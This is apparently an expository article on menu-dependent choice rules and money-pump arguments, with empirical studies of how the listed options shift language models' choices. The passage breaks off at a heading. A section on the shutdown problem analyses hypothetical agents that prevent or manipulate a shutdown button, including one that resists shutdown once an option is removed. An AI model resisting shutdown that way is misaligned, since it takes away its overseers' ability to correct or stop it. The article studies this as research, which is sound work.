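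A quantiliser starts with a *base distribution* over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top share $q$ of the base distribution, and samples from that share. If $\gamma(a)$ is the base probability of action $a$, the quantiliser takes $a$ with probability $\gamma(a)/q$ when $a$ lies wholly inside the top share, and with probability zero when $a$ lies wholly outside it. An action on the boundary gets the remaining probability.

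Let $a$ be better than $b$ and $b$ better than $c$, with a uniform base distribution and $q = 1/2$. From $\{a, b\}$, option $a$ fills the top half by itself, so the agent always takes $a$. From $\{a, b, c\}$, each option has a base probability of 1/3, so the top half contains all of $a$'s share (1/3) and half of $b$'s (1/6). Dividing these by 1/2 gives probabilities of 2/3 for $a$ and 1/3 for $b$.

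Adding the worst option therefore raises the probability of b from 0 to 1/3, which violates regularity. The top half depends on what is on the menu, so adding bad options lets worse choices into it. If the menu contained a, b and three bad options, the agent would choose a bad one a fifth of the time.

The effect shrinks if the base distribution gives the added option a low probability. Suppose c has a base probability of $\varepsilon$, at most 1/2, and a and b share the rest equally. Then adding c raises the probability of b from 0 to exactly $\varepsilon$. Adding a bizarre action that people would take one time in a thousand therefore barely changes the agent's choice probabilities, whereas a uniform base distribution would give that action the same probability as any other.

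If the agent counts as accepting every option it might take, alpha fails in the same example. Beta fails when we add a fourth option better than a, because the top half is then the new option and a, so the agent still accepts a but no longer accepts b. Gamma fails when p and q′ are both better than x, and w is worse. The agent sometimes takes x from {p, x, w} and from {q′, x, w}, where x ranks second of three, but never from {p, q′, x, w}, where it ranks third.

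What the designer gets in return is a limit on harm. The quantiliser takes no action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does. So for any cost $k(a)$ that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,k(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \gamma(a)\,k(a),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the quantiliser's probability of taking a. If people would crash the market once in a million attempts, a quantiliser that samples from the top tenth would do so at most once in 100,000. A maximiser has no such limit, and might crash the market every time.

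The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and it weakens when the agent acts repeatedly. A quantiliser that can make a single action ten times as likely as under the base distribution can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely over two separate decisions. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games and when normal actions tend to have extremely good or bad results.

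Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards: driving a car out of a valley, controlling a hopping robot, and playing video pinball. The quantilisers learned from the human demonstrations that scored highest on the faulty reward. In all three tasks they did better on the true goal than agents trained to maximise the faulty reward. However, they clearly beat an agent that imitated all the demonstrations only in the robot task, and only when they learned from just the top 1%. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than that agent. Most of the protection in these tests seems to have come from imitating people rather than from selecting the highest-scoring demonstrations.

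### Satisficing

MIRI describes quantilising as a formal version of *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough. From the 1950s, Simon argued that people satisfice because they lack the information and computing power to find the best option. In Tyson's formulation, the agent accepts every option whose utility is at least a threshold $\theta(A)$, which may depend on the menu $A$.

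Satisficing breaks none of the conditions if the threshold $\theta$ is the same for every menu. If the agent takes the best available option when nothing reaches the threshold, it behaves exactly like a maximiser of $\min(u(x), \theta)$, for whom all the satisfactory options are tied. Its choices come from a ranking with ties, so alpha, beta and gamma all hold. They also hold if the agent works down a list and takes the first satisfactory option, as long as removing an option doesn't reorder the rest.

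People often judge whether an option is good enough by comparing it with the others on offer. Someone new to a city might reject any flat worse than the average of those the agent shows them. If the agent shows them two flats, worth 5 and 4, the average is 4.5 and only the better one is acceptable. Adding a flat worth 0 lowers the average to 3, so both become acceptable, which violates alpha. Adding another worth 10 raises the average to 4.75, so the flat worth 5 is still acceptable but the one worth 4 isn't, which violates beta.

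Gamma can fail too. A flat worth 3.5 is above average on a list with one worth 6 and one worth 0. It is still above average if a different flat worth 6 replaces the one worth 6, but it is below average when all four flats are on the list.

A threshold can depend on the menu without violating alpha. Suppose the flat-hunter accepts anything within 1 point of the best flat available. Removing flats can only lower the best value, so an acceptable flat stays acceptable. Gamma also holds, because the best flat on a combined list was already the best on one of the original lists. The rule violates only beta. Flats worth 5 and 4.5 are both acceptable when they are the only two available, but adding a flat worth 5.7 rules out the one worth 4.5 and leaves the one worth 5 acceptable.

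Tyson studies agents that become less discriminating as the menu grows. In the main example, options w, x, y and z are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. From {x, y, z} the agent accepts only z, but from all four it accepts x, y and z. Adding w, which the agent never takes when anything else is available, can therefore lower the value of its choice by up to 2. Tyson notes that advertising or the layout of a shop could determine which acceptable option such a buyer takes.

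Tyson also identifies a restriction on the threshold under which beta and gamma hold, even though alpha may fail. When the menu grows, the threshold must stay the same, fall, or rise above everything on the old menu. An average threshold violates this restriction in the example above, because adding the flat worth 10 raises the threshold past the flat worth 4 but not past the one worth 5.

### Shortlisting in two stages

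Another way to save effort is to eliminate options by one criterion and choose among the survivors by a second. In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti (2007) describe an arbitrator who first rejects any settlement if another available one is better for everybody, and then picks the fairest of the rest. Among three settlements, c is better than a for everybody, and no other pair can be ranked this way. Settlement a is fairer than b, and b is fairer than c.

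From {a, b, c}, the arbitrator rejects a because of c, then picks b over c as fairer. From {a, b}, nothing eliminates a, so the arbitrator picks a. Removing c changes the choice from b to a, which violates alpha. Neither criterion is unreasonable or depends on the menu, but the choice does, because c can eliminate a and then lose to b.

With shortlisting, unlike minimax regret, the inconsistency shows up in pairwise choices. The arbitrator picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, which is a cycle. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if an agent applies any number of criteria in a fixed order and its choices don't fit a single ranking, its pairwise choices contain a cycle. An option that wins all its pairs cannot be eliminated, because the first criterion to compare it with a given rival favours it. So no sequence of criteria can reproduce the choices of the regret minimiser, who picks c from both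 pairs that include it but b from all three options.

With two stages, the agent's choices always satisfy gamma and one further condition. If it picks x over y from the pair, and also picks x from a large menu containing y, then it never picks y from a subset of the large menu that contains both. Manzini and Mariotti prove that these two conditions are also sufficient. On three options, two-stage shortlisting can therefore produce exactly the 12 single-valued choice functions that satisfy gamma.

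They think the rule explains cycles in people's choices, and cite an experiment in which 64% of participants had at least one cycle among three options. Katsimpokis and colleagues describe later reanalyses that found little evidence of intransitive choice, so there is less need for that explanation. The rule could still be common, since many shortlists never produce a cycle. An investor who discards portfolios that are much riskier than others on offer, then picks the one with the highest expected return, might go years without a cycle.

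### The rules compared

In the table, an option counts as accepted for the quantiliser if the agent might take it. For the other rules, the regularity column gives results assuming that the agent picks among the accepted options with equal probability. "Fails" means that the rule violates the condition for some menus, not all.

| Rule | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
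| Maximin safety | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Best under some weighting | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails, but holds if the agent draws a weighting |
| Quantilising | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Satisficing, fixed threshold | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Satisficing, within a margin of the best | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Satisficing, menu average | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
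| Satisficing, Tyson's restricted threshold | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Two-stage shortlisting, one final pick | Fails | Holds trivially | Holds | Fails |

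## Whether menu-dependent agents can be exploited

Regret minimisers, quantilisers and shortlisters all have reasons for choosing as they do. Critics who still call such choices irrational often argue that someone could take money from the agent and give nothing in return.

### A fee for the pie

The diner who takes brownies from {pie, brownies, mousse} but pie from {pie, brownies} seems easy to exploit.

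1. A waiter offers all three desserts free of charge, and the diner takes the brownies.
2. The waiter announces that the mousse has run out.
3. The waiter offers to swap the brownies for pie for $1. With only those two desserts left, the diner prefers pie and pays.

The diner now has pie and $1 less, after turning down free pie a few minutes earlier. This is a loss no matter how the diner ranks pie against brownies, because free pie is better than the same pie for $1.

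If the waiter then finds more mousse, the diner will want brownies again and may pay another dollar to swap back. The waiter can repeat this all evening without serving any mousse. Philosophers call an agent in this position a *money pump*.

The regret minimiser from the previous section, with payoffs of (10, 0) for a, (4, 4) for b and (0, 12) for c, chooses b from all three. Once c is removed, its largest possible regret is $4 + f$ if it swaps b for a at a fee of $f$, and $6 - f$ if it keeps b, so it pays any fee below 1 to swap. If c then returns, and the agent can swap a for either b or c at the same price, it pays any fee below 3 to get b back. It can therefore lose almost 4 in fees each round. Fees it has already paid lower all its payoffs equally and leave its regrets unchanged, so it will keep paying if the rounds repeat.

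*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that the amount of money someone could pump from a consumer is a useful measure of how far the consumer departs from maximising a stable utility function. Similarly, a diner who would pay at most a cent to switch desserts has a smaller problem than one who would pay $5, although both violate alpha.

The trick relies on three assumptions about the diner. One is that the diner takes the brownies without considering what the waiter might do next.

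Another assumption is that the diner ignores the first menu once the mousse has gone. Not every menu-dependent agent does this. A customer who orders steak after seeing frog's legs on the menu has learned that the kitchen is good. He still knows this if the frog's legs run out, so he has no reason to pay to switch back to chicken. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, objects to this assumption in general. The assumption does hold for a language model that is given each menu in a fresh conversation, but a model that makes both choices in one conversation can still read the first menu.

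The diner must also prefer pie by enough to cover the fee. The last choice is between brownies and pie for $1, and violating alpha doesn't determine which the diner picks. If the diner likes pie and brownies equally and just breaks the tie differently on each menu, even a one-cent fee will be too much.

### Planning ahead

A diner who knows the waiter's plan can work backwards from the last step. Taking the brownies will lead to paying $1 for pie, so at the start the diner compares free pie, pie for $1, and free mousse. The diner takes the free pie or the mousse and loses nothing. A regret minimiser who foresaw the swap would compare a, a with a fee, and c. It would take c, because c's largest regret is 10 and a's is 12.

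This way of reasoning is called *backward induction*. It protects the diner from the waiter's first trick, but the waiter can exploit the diner's use of it by asking for the money at the start.

Suppose the diner already has the pie. The waiter offers to go away for $1. If the diner refuses, the waiter will bring brownies and mousse and allow a free swap for either. The diner foresees choosing brownies from the three desserts, so the choice seems to be between paying $1 to keep the pie and ending up with brownies. The diner prefers the pie, even at that price, and pays, although refusing the offer and then keeping the pie would have cost nothing. A regret minimiser who starts with option a would likewise pay any fee below 1 to keep it.

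This second trick uses only the two choices that violate alpha and a small enough fee. But it also assumes that the diner compares pie for $1 with brownies as if nothing else were on the menu. The mousse is still available at that point, and its presence makes the diner favour brownies.

Whether the regret minimiser pays the fee also depends on which menu it uses to measure regret. If it considers only the outcomes it expects to end up with, it pays. If it considers every outcome it could still get, b has the lowest maximum regret, at 8, so the agent refuses to pay and then takes b. A choice function doesn't determine which menu is right, because it describes single choices rather than sequences of choices.

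### Gustafsson's defence of money pumps

Philosophers developed money-pump arguments mainly to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. In the opening story of *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean holds three contracts, A, B, and C, and a new professor prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, the professor pays $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

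Foresight would have saved the professor $40. The professor would have known that taking B would lead to paying for A, and so would have stopped at C, which is better than A even after one payment. Gustafsson therefore puts the payment first, as in the waiter's second trick. The dean offers to let the professor keep A for a small fee. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer to exchange A for B, and if the professor refuses again, the dean will offer C. The professor would accept C at the last step, so the second choice is between B and C, and the professor would take B. The first choice is therefore between B and keeping A for a fee. The professor prefers A and pays to keep it. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty instead responds to the appeal to foresight by applying dominance reasoning to a modified pump.

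Gustafsson's money pump against cyclic preferences uses only comparisons between two options, so it can't exploit an agent whose pairwise choices fit a ranking. The regret minimiser ranks c above a and a above b when choosing from pairs. To exploit it, someone has to offer it all three options at once at some point.

The argument against cycles needs several principles, which Gustafsson lists.

| Principle | What it says |
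|---|---|
| Backward induction | Agents predict their later choices and take them into account, at least at stages they can reach without choosing irrationally. |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. |
| Continuity of preference | An agent that strictly prefers one option to another still prefers it after some small loss. |
| Decision-tree separability | Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. |
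| Preferential invulnerability | Preferences that force an irrational choice in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. |
| Possibility | The series of offers could take place. |

Under preferential invulnerability, it doesn't matter whether anyone will ever try to exploit the agent. Gustafsson argues that being rational shouldn't depend on the luck of never meeting an exploiter.

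Separability is more controversial. It implies that once the mousse has run out, it should not affect whether the diner swaps brownies for pie. Menu dependence alone doesn't conflict with this, since the mousse influences the diner's first choice while it is still available. But a diner who rejects separability can avoid the waiter's first trick by choosing brownies and sticking to them. This is *resolute choice*, following a plan even when one would choose differently without it.

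*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but denies that rationality requires being resolute, on the grounds that rationality applies to each action and not to the whole course of action. It also questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational.

Gustafsson thinks resoluteness is no defence. A diner who keeps the brownies while preferring pie for $1 is choosing against their own preference. If making the plan changes the diner's preferences, the original preferences were still the problem. The diner might instead care about never paying for something that was once free. Gustafsson replies that the chance of free pie is a sunk cost by then, and that caring about it for its own sake is irrational.

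The sunk-cost reply is plausible for the diner, who presumably just wants a nice dessert. It's less convincing for agents with a rule about what they may accept after turning something down, because it depends on a view about what people may reasonably care about. Gustafsson acknowledges that such a view goes beyond purely formal decision theory. Deciding whether Maurice could reasonably distinguish between two ways of staying at home required the same kind of judgement.

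### Inconsistency without exploitation

In 2001, the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden formally defined invulnerability to money pumps. An agent could meet that definition by refusing every trade, so they added a second requirement, *maximal opportunism*. They proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency conditions.

An inconsistent agent could protect itself by never paying for anything that was, or still is, available for free. A diner who follows this rule refuses both of the waiter's paid offers, so the waiter earns nothing. The diner would still accept a free swap from brownies to pie once the mousse has run out. In any new restaurant, the diner still chooses brownies from the three desserts and pie from the two, so a menu-removal experiment would record the same violation of alpha as before.

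Cubitt and Sugden also identified two conditions that, together with maximal opportunism, do imply a ranking. The resulting choices also satisfy the *sure-thing principle*, the principle that a comparison between two options should not depend on states in which they have the same result. But anyone who derives a ranking this way has to defend those two conditions as well, because avoiding money pumps does not by itself imply a ranking.

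Cubitt and Sugden's result is compatible with Gustafsson's argument. They show that some inconsistent behaviour is safe from exploitation, and Gustafsson can reply that the cautious diner stays safe only by giving weight to sunk costs. That is a serious objection to the claim that the diner is rational, but a much weaker one to the claim that nobody can take the diner's money.

Conversely, an agent can satisfy alpha and still be money-pumped. Consider an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent ranks bets on the colour of a ball drawn from it by their lowest possible chance of winning. It therefore prefers a bet on red, with a chance of 1/3, to a bet on black, whose chance might be zero. It also prefers black-or-yellow, with a chance of 2/3, to red-or-yellow, whose chance might be only 1/3. Many people share these preferences, which Daniel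 Ellsberg made famous. The agent's preferences come from a single ranking, so its choices among such bets satisfy both alpha and beta.

In Gustafsson's pump for this case, roughly, a coin toss decides which bet the agent will hold for a $100 prize. Heads gives it red-or-yellow, and tails gives it black. Before the toss, its overall chance of winning is exactly 1/2, whatever the urn contains. After the toss, an exploiter will offer a swap for $2, to black-or-yellow after heads or to red after tails. The agent would accept either swap. But before the toss, planning to accept whichever swap is offered also gives it a chance of exactly 1/2, and costs $2. So if the exploiter offers before the toss to go away for $1, the agent pays. It could have kept the original arrangement for free by refusing every offer.

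Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that agents with preferences like Ellsberg's are subject to money pumps under general conditions. Their argument doesn't assume that rational agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice. Passing a test of contraction consistency therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe from exploitation.

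### Will capable AI systems become coherent?

Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, but some writers on AI safety have used similar arguments to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, because otherwise they would lose things they value. If these writers are right, menu dependence should disappear as systems become more capable, except where a fuller description of the options explains it.

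AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defends a weaker claim, that systems with preferences face some pressure to become more coherent. For this pressure to change a system without outside intervention, roughly four things have to be true:

- The system can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make fixing it a priority.
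- The prospect of loss motivates the system to become coherent.
- The system can change its own preferences.

Developers could also make the change themselves. AI Impacts adds that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

Unlike Gustafsson's argument, this prediction depends on how often systems meet exploiters. An AI system that shops for many people could be an attractive target, since a seller who found an effective decoy could use it on every copy of the system. The seller could do this without a money pump, by adding an option that steers the system towards a more profitable product, and resolute choice and a good memory do nothing to prevent that loss.

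The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the stronger prediction rests on a mistake, because there are no "coherence theorems" of the kind its supporters cite. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, but their theorem isn't about exploitation. *Dutch book* arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The *complete class theorem* concerns strategies that do worse than another in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are more relevant, but they are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions like those Gustafsson lists.

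Thornley is surely right that the cited theorems don't establish the prediction. The weaker claim about pressure could still be true, but it concerns what will happen to real systems, so settling it requires evidence about how developers build and use them.

Thornley also proposes that agents avoid exploitation by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. An agent with incomplete preferences can always follow this policy without choosing against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can plan ahead.

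The policy would also protect the diner, by forbidding them to pay $1 for pie after turning it down for free. But the diner then has to keep the brownies while preferring the pie. Thornley's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that preferences stay the same across menus. So a menu-dependent system may have some reason to change its preferences that a system with incomplete preferences lacks.

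### Menu independence and the shutdown problem

The assumption that preferences don't vary with the menu also appears in a theorem about shutting down AI systems. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In the basic situation, the agent can leave the button alone, try to stop it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed. Suppose these actions give the agent a 50%, 90% and 10% chance of staying on. According to Thornley's First Theorem, under six conditions, an agent that prefers staying on to being shut down will reliably try to stop the button from being pressed, and one that prefers being shut down will reliably try to get it pressed.

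The first condition is Option Set Independence. If the agent considers X at least as good as Y given one set of options, it must do so given every set that contains both. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the theorem and calls this condition Menu-Independence.

In the proof, each action is a lottery between staying on and shutting down. Under Better Chances, another of the six conditions, an agent that prefers one outcome to another also prefers a higher chance of the preferred outcome. An agent that would rather stay on therefore prefers a 90% chance of staying on to a 50% or 10% chance. The remaining conditions ensure, among other things, that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.

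Menu independence links these comparisons. The agent never chooses directly between certainly staying on and certainly shutting down, because its menu consists of the three actions. Without menu independence, an agent that would prefer staying on in the direct choice might not prefer preventing the button from being pressed to leaving it alone when a third action is available.

The condition is about preferences, so an agent can satisfy it and still violate beta. The job-seeker with the orchestra and law-firm offers violates beta, but she satisfies the condition because she compares any two offers in the same way whatever else is available. Her preferences are incomplete, which the First Theorem allows.

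Thornley's two other theorems also assume menu independence. The second, which also assumes completeness and transitivity, limits how often an agent can lack a preference about when it shuts down. Suppose an agent can have a short life or a long one, and can discover between zero and five facts in either. If it always prefers the life with more facts when two lives are the same length, it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, and so may have a reason to tamper with the button. According to the third theorem, agents with even a little patience will sometimes sacrifice some of their goals now to manipulate the button later.

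Thorstad notes that Sen challenged menu independence in 1993, but doesn't contest it here. Thorstad objects that people's request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, which might make the agent prefer to shut down, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes wouldn't be indifferent to tampering with the shutdown button after they had asked it to stop.

A menu-dependent agent falls outside the First Theorem but may still resist shutdown. Suppose an agent can prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, leave it alone, or cause it to be pressed. When it has all three options, it takes the middle course and leaves the button alone. Otherwise, it takes whichever action gives it the best chance of staying on. If engineers remove the agent's ability to cause the pressing, perhaps as a precaution, it will try to prevent the pressing. This is the same kind of reversal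 as the diner's, and tests that always offered all three actions would miss it.

Thornley gives the example of Stuart Armstrong's 2015 proposal to add a correcting term to an agent's utility function. The term would vary to keep the agent indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. Such an agent would violate menu independence. Thornley thinks the approach shows some promise, but notes that Nate Soares and colleagues found several ways in which these agents still fail to be shutdownable.

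## Why the listed options change a language model's choice

A language model scores each option based on a prompt that also lists the others, so changing the menu can change the scores of the options that remain.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with the survey question "How important is family in your life?" If the possible answers include "not at all important", a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Removing "not at all important", which had hardly any probability, might change these figures to 75% and 15%. The odds between the two remaining answers would fall from 12:1 to 5:1, a shift of 0.88 nats. Putting the deleted answer back makes "very important" more likely, which violates regularity. The shift may be justified, though, because removing the harshest answer leaves "not very important" at the bottom of the scale, which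 may slightly change its meaning.

### A Luce model within each prompt

*Softmax* is the rule that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster prove that, for a single prompt, softmax is exactly a random utility model. Each token's score is its fixed utility, and the temperature $\tau$ sets the size of the random shocks. This is Luce's model, with weight $\exp(u_i/\tau)$ for a token with score $u_i$.

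This Luce model covers the answers that could follow one particular prompt. Suppose the prompt lists options A, B and C. An experimenter could block the answer C while leaving the prompt alone, and the odds of A against B would stay the same because their scores would. But if the experimenter deletes option C from the prompt, the model computes new scores. Write $x$ for the original prompt and $x'$ for the shorter one. The log-odds of A against B then change by

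$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\big[u_A(x') - u_B(x')\big] - \big[u_A(x) - u_B(x)\big]\Big).$$

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that deleting one option not change the relative probabilities of any two that remain. The softmax rule doesn't guarantee this. It would hold for every deletion only if the model had learned to score each pair of options without regard to the rest of the list.

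Deleting an option also changes other parts of the prompt. Later options move up, their letters may change, and "You have three options" becomes "You have two options". Any of these changes could affect how likely the model is to choose each remaining option, whatever the deleted option was.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster measured such shifts in seven models with public weights and five commercial ones. Each prompt described portfolios with expected returns between 2% and 18% and standard deviations between 10% and 55%, and the model answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. The sample dates from June 2026 and includes some older models, such as GPT-4o.

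They ran six tests, each scored from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect consistency.

| Test | Requirement | Range of model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the letters on offer | 0.76–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two copies of the same portfolio are equally likely | 0.00–0.84 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.00 |
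| Transitivity | Choices from pairs contain no cycle | 0.86–1.00 |
| Continuity | A portfolio that gradually improves from worse than another to better passes a point of indifference | 1.00 |
| IIA | Adding a portfolio worse than both others leaves their odds unchanged | 0.12–0.92 |

For the IIA test, let $D$ be the log-odds between two portfolios when only those two are available, minus their log-odds when the third is also listed. The index is

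$$\mathcal I = \frac{2}{1 + \exp(|D|)}.$$

It equals 1 if the odds don't move and 0.5 if they shift by 1.10 nats.

Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's attitude to risk. They gave a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, the utility

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2),$$

and assumed that the log-odds between two portfolios are $\kappa$ times the difference in $V$. A positive $\beta$ means that the model is risk averse, and a large $\kappa$ means that its choices respond strongly to differences in utility. All twelve models were risk averse, with $\beta$ between about 0.003 and 0.011.

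| Model | IIA | Reflexivity | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
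| Ministral 3 8B | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B do badly on both reflexivity and IIA, which leads Buchanan and Foster to suggest that sensitivity to position causes much of the failure on IIA. The table supports this only weakly, since the correlation between the reflexivity and IIA indices across the twelve models is about 0.24, and Gemini and Ministral score high on IIA despite treating identical portfolios very unequally.

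The strength of a model's preferences may matter more. Among the seven models with public weights, the ranking by IIA index is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by $\kappa$. If an added portfolio changes every utility difference by 10%, log-odds of 10 nats shift by 1 nat, but log-odds of 1 nat shift by only 0.1 nats. Llama 3.1 8B may therefore score high partly because it responds weakly to differences between portfolios.

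The five commercial models don't follow this pattern. Buchanan and Foster had to estimate probabilities for the four from OpenAI and Anthropic from samples, with 50 replies to each three-option prompt. Two samples of 50 replies to an evenly split question would differ by about 0.3 nats on average by chance alone, so these models' true scores are probably somewhat higher.

The models in this study usually had strong preferences, so an added portfolio could change the odds greatly without changing which of the original two they preferred. For example, a drop of 1 nat in the log-odds lowers a probability of 99.8% only to 99.5%.

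### Position and labels

When both options describe the same portfolio, a preference for one of them can only come from its position or the letter that labels it. Buchanan and Foster replaced the letters with random tokens and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that the preference comes from position.

Each pair was presented in both orders to separate the effect of position from that of content. If the content of the portfolio listed first in the original order gives it an advantage of $d$ nats, and being listed first adds $\alpha$, then the log-odds of choosing the first position are $\alpha + d$ in the original order and $\alpha - d$ in the reversed order. Half the difference is $d$, and half the sum is $\alpha$. The model picks the same position both times whenever $|\alpha|$ is larger than $|d|$.

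For the seven models with public weights, they counted how often this happened.

| Type of pair | Average strength of preference, in nats | Same position chosen both times |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| The higher return comes with higher risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| The two have equal estimated utility | 1.8 | 42% |

Position therefore determined many of the close choices but had no effect when one portfolio was plainly better. In the closest pairs, the rate ranged from 27% for Gemma 2 to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B. An added option is also most likely to change the answer when the choice is close, so a menu-removal experiment that focuses on close choices has to vary the order of the options.

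The position effect varies between sets of menus, so a single estimate can't be subtracted everywhere. For Qwen 3 8B, $\alpha$ was 0.30 on one set of menus, favouring the first option, but averaged −0.99 over ten random sets, favouring the second. Letting a model reason first increased the effect in the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way. For Llama 3.1 8B, it grew from 0.17 to 2.63 nats. Reasoning also raised $\kappa$, but by a smaller factor.

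### A pre-registered test with one added option

Sampling noise makes shifts in the odds look larger than they are. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a study designed to remove this bias. The researchers tested Jev, a commercial model that receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis before making 299,463 calls to the model.

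The task was to sort bank customers' messages, requests to a digital assistant, and news stories into categories. Unlike the portfolio choices, these questions have correct answers. For each text, Rajput and colleagues tracked the log-odds between the correct label and the wrong label that Jev rated highest. They measured shifts on the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, for which both labels had received at least 5%.

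Jev often returns slightly different probabilities when it gets the same call twice, so they ran every list of options twice. Let $\Delta L$ be the change in log-odds when a third option joins the first two, and let $n_2$ and $n_3$ be the differences between repeated runs with two and three options. For each text they computed

$$y = \Delta L^2 - \frac{n_2^2 + n_3^2}{2}.$$

If each measurement is the true value plus independent noise, $\Delta L^2$ averages to the square of the true shift plus the noise variances of the two measurements. The squared difference between two repeats averages to twice the noise variance of a single run, so subtracting half of each squared difference leaves, on average, only the squared shift. The square root of the average $y$ gives the typical size of the systematic shift.

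The table gives this size for the bank and assistant messages. The last column gives the share of all bank messages whose top answer changed in either of the two orders tested.

| Added option | Typical shift, in nats | Top answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| A label from an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | 5.6% |
| A random label from the same task | 0.20–0.21 | 5.8% |
| A label similar to the correct one | 0.26–0.31 | 5.3% |
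| A label similar to the wrong one | 0.24–0.32 | 5.4% |
| A paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.43–0.52 | 14.7% |

The run-to-run noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, and repeating an identical call changed the top answer about 1% of the time. Even the unrelated label, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, moved the odds. A shift of 0.3 nats would move a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%. That rarely changes the answer, but it can change which messages a company sends to a human if it sends every message below 70%.

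Adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer, which moved the odds towards the correct one by 0.10 nats on average. This is the similarity effect, which runs opposite to the attraction effect. The shift was 0.18 nats when the new label came first in the list instead of last, so both the label's position and its content affected the choice.

The paraphrase acts as a clone of the wrong answer, like the second bus. Luce's model predicts that adding it lowers the correct answer's probability from 65.6% to about 49%, while elimination by aspects predicts no change. Jev gave the correct answer 64.0%, close to what elimination by aspects predicts. But elimination by aspects also predicts an even split between the wrong answer and its paraphrase, and the paraphrase got only about a third of their combined share. The log-odds of the correct answer against the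 original wrong one therefore rose by 0.37 nats, roughly halfway between the predictions of Luce's model (zero) and elimination by aspects (0.69 nats).

As with the buses, this violation of IIA is mostly to Jev's credit. The effect of the unrelated label is harder to defend.

Longer lists moved the odds further. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 nats at four options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. At 255 options, the odds moved against the correct answer on average, and accuracy over all the texts fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. When the researchers added all the task's own labels before any unrelated ones, the shift at 255 options was 0.80 nats.

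Two further checks narrow down the cause. Giving the options names like "Option 37" and moving the original labels into descriptions left the shifts as large or larger. Adding up to 128 other questions to the same call changed the average probability of the correct answer by less than 0.1 percentage points. Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev scores the options in each question jointly, but they couldn't look inside the model to check.

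### Scoring options together or separately

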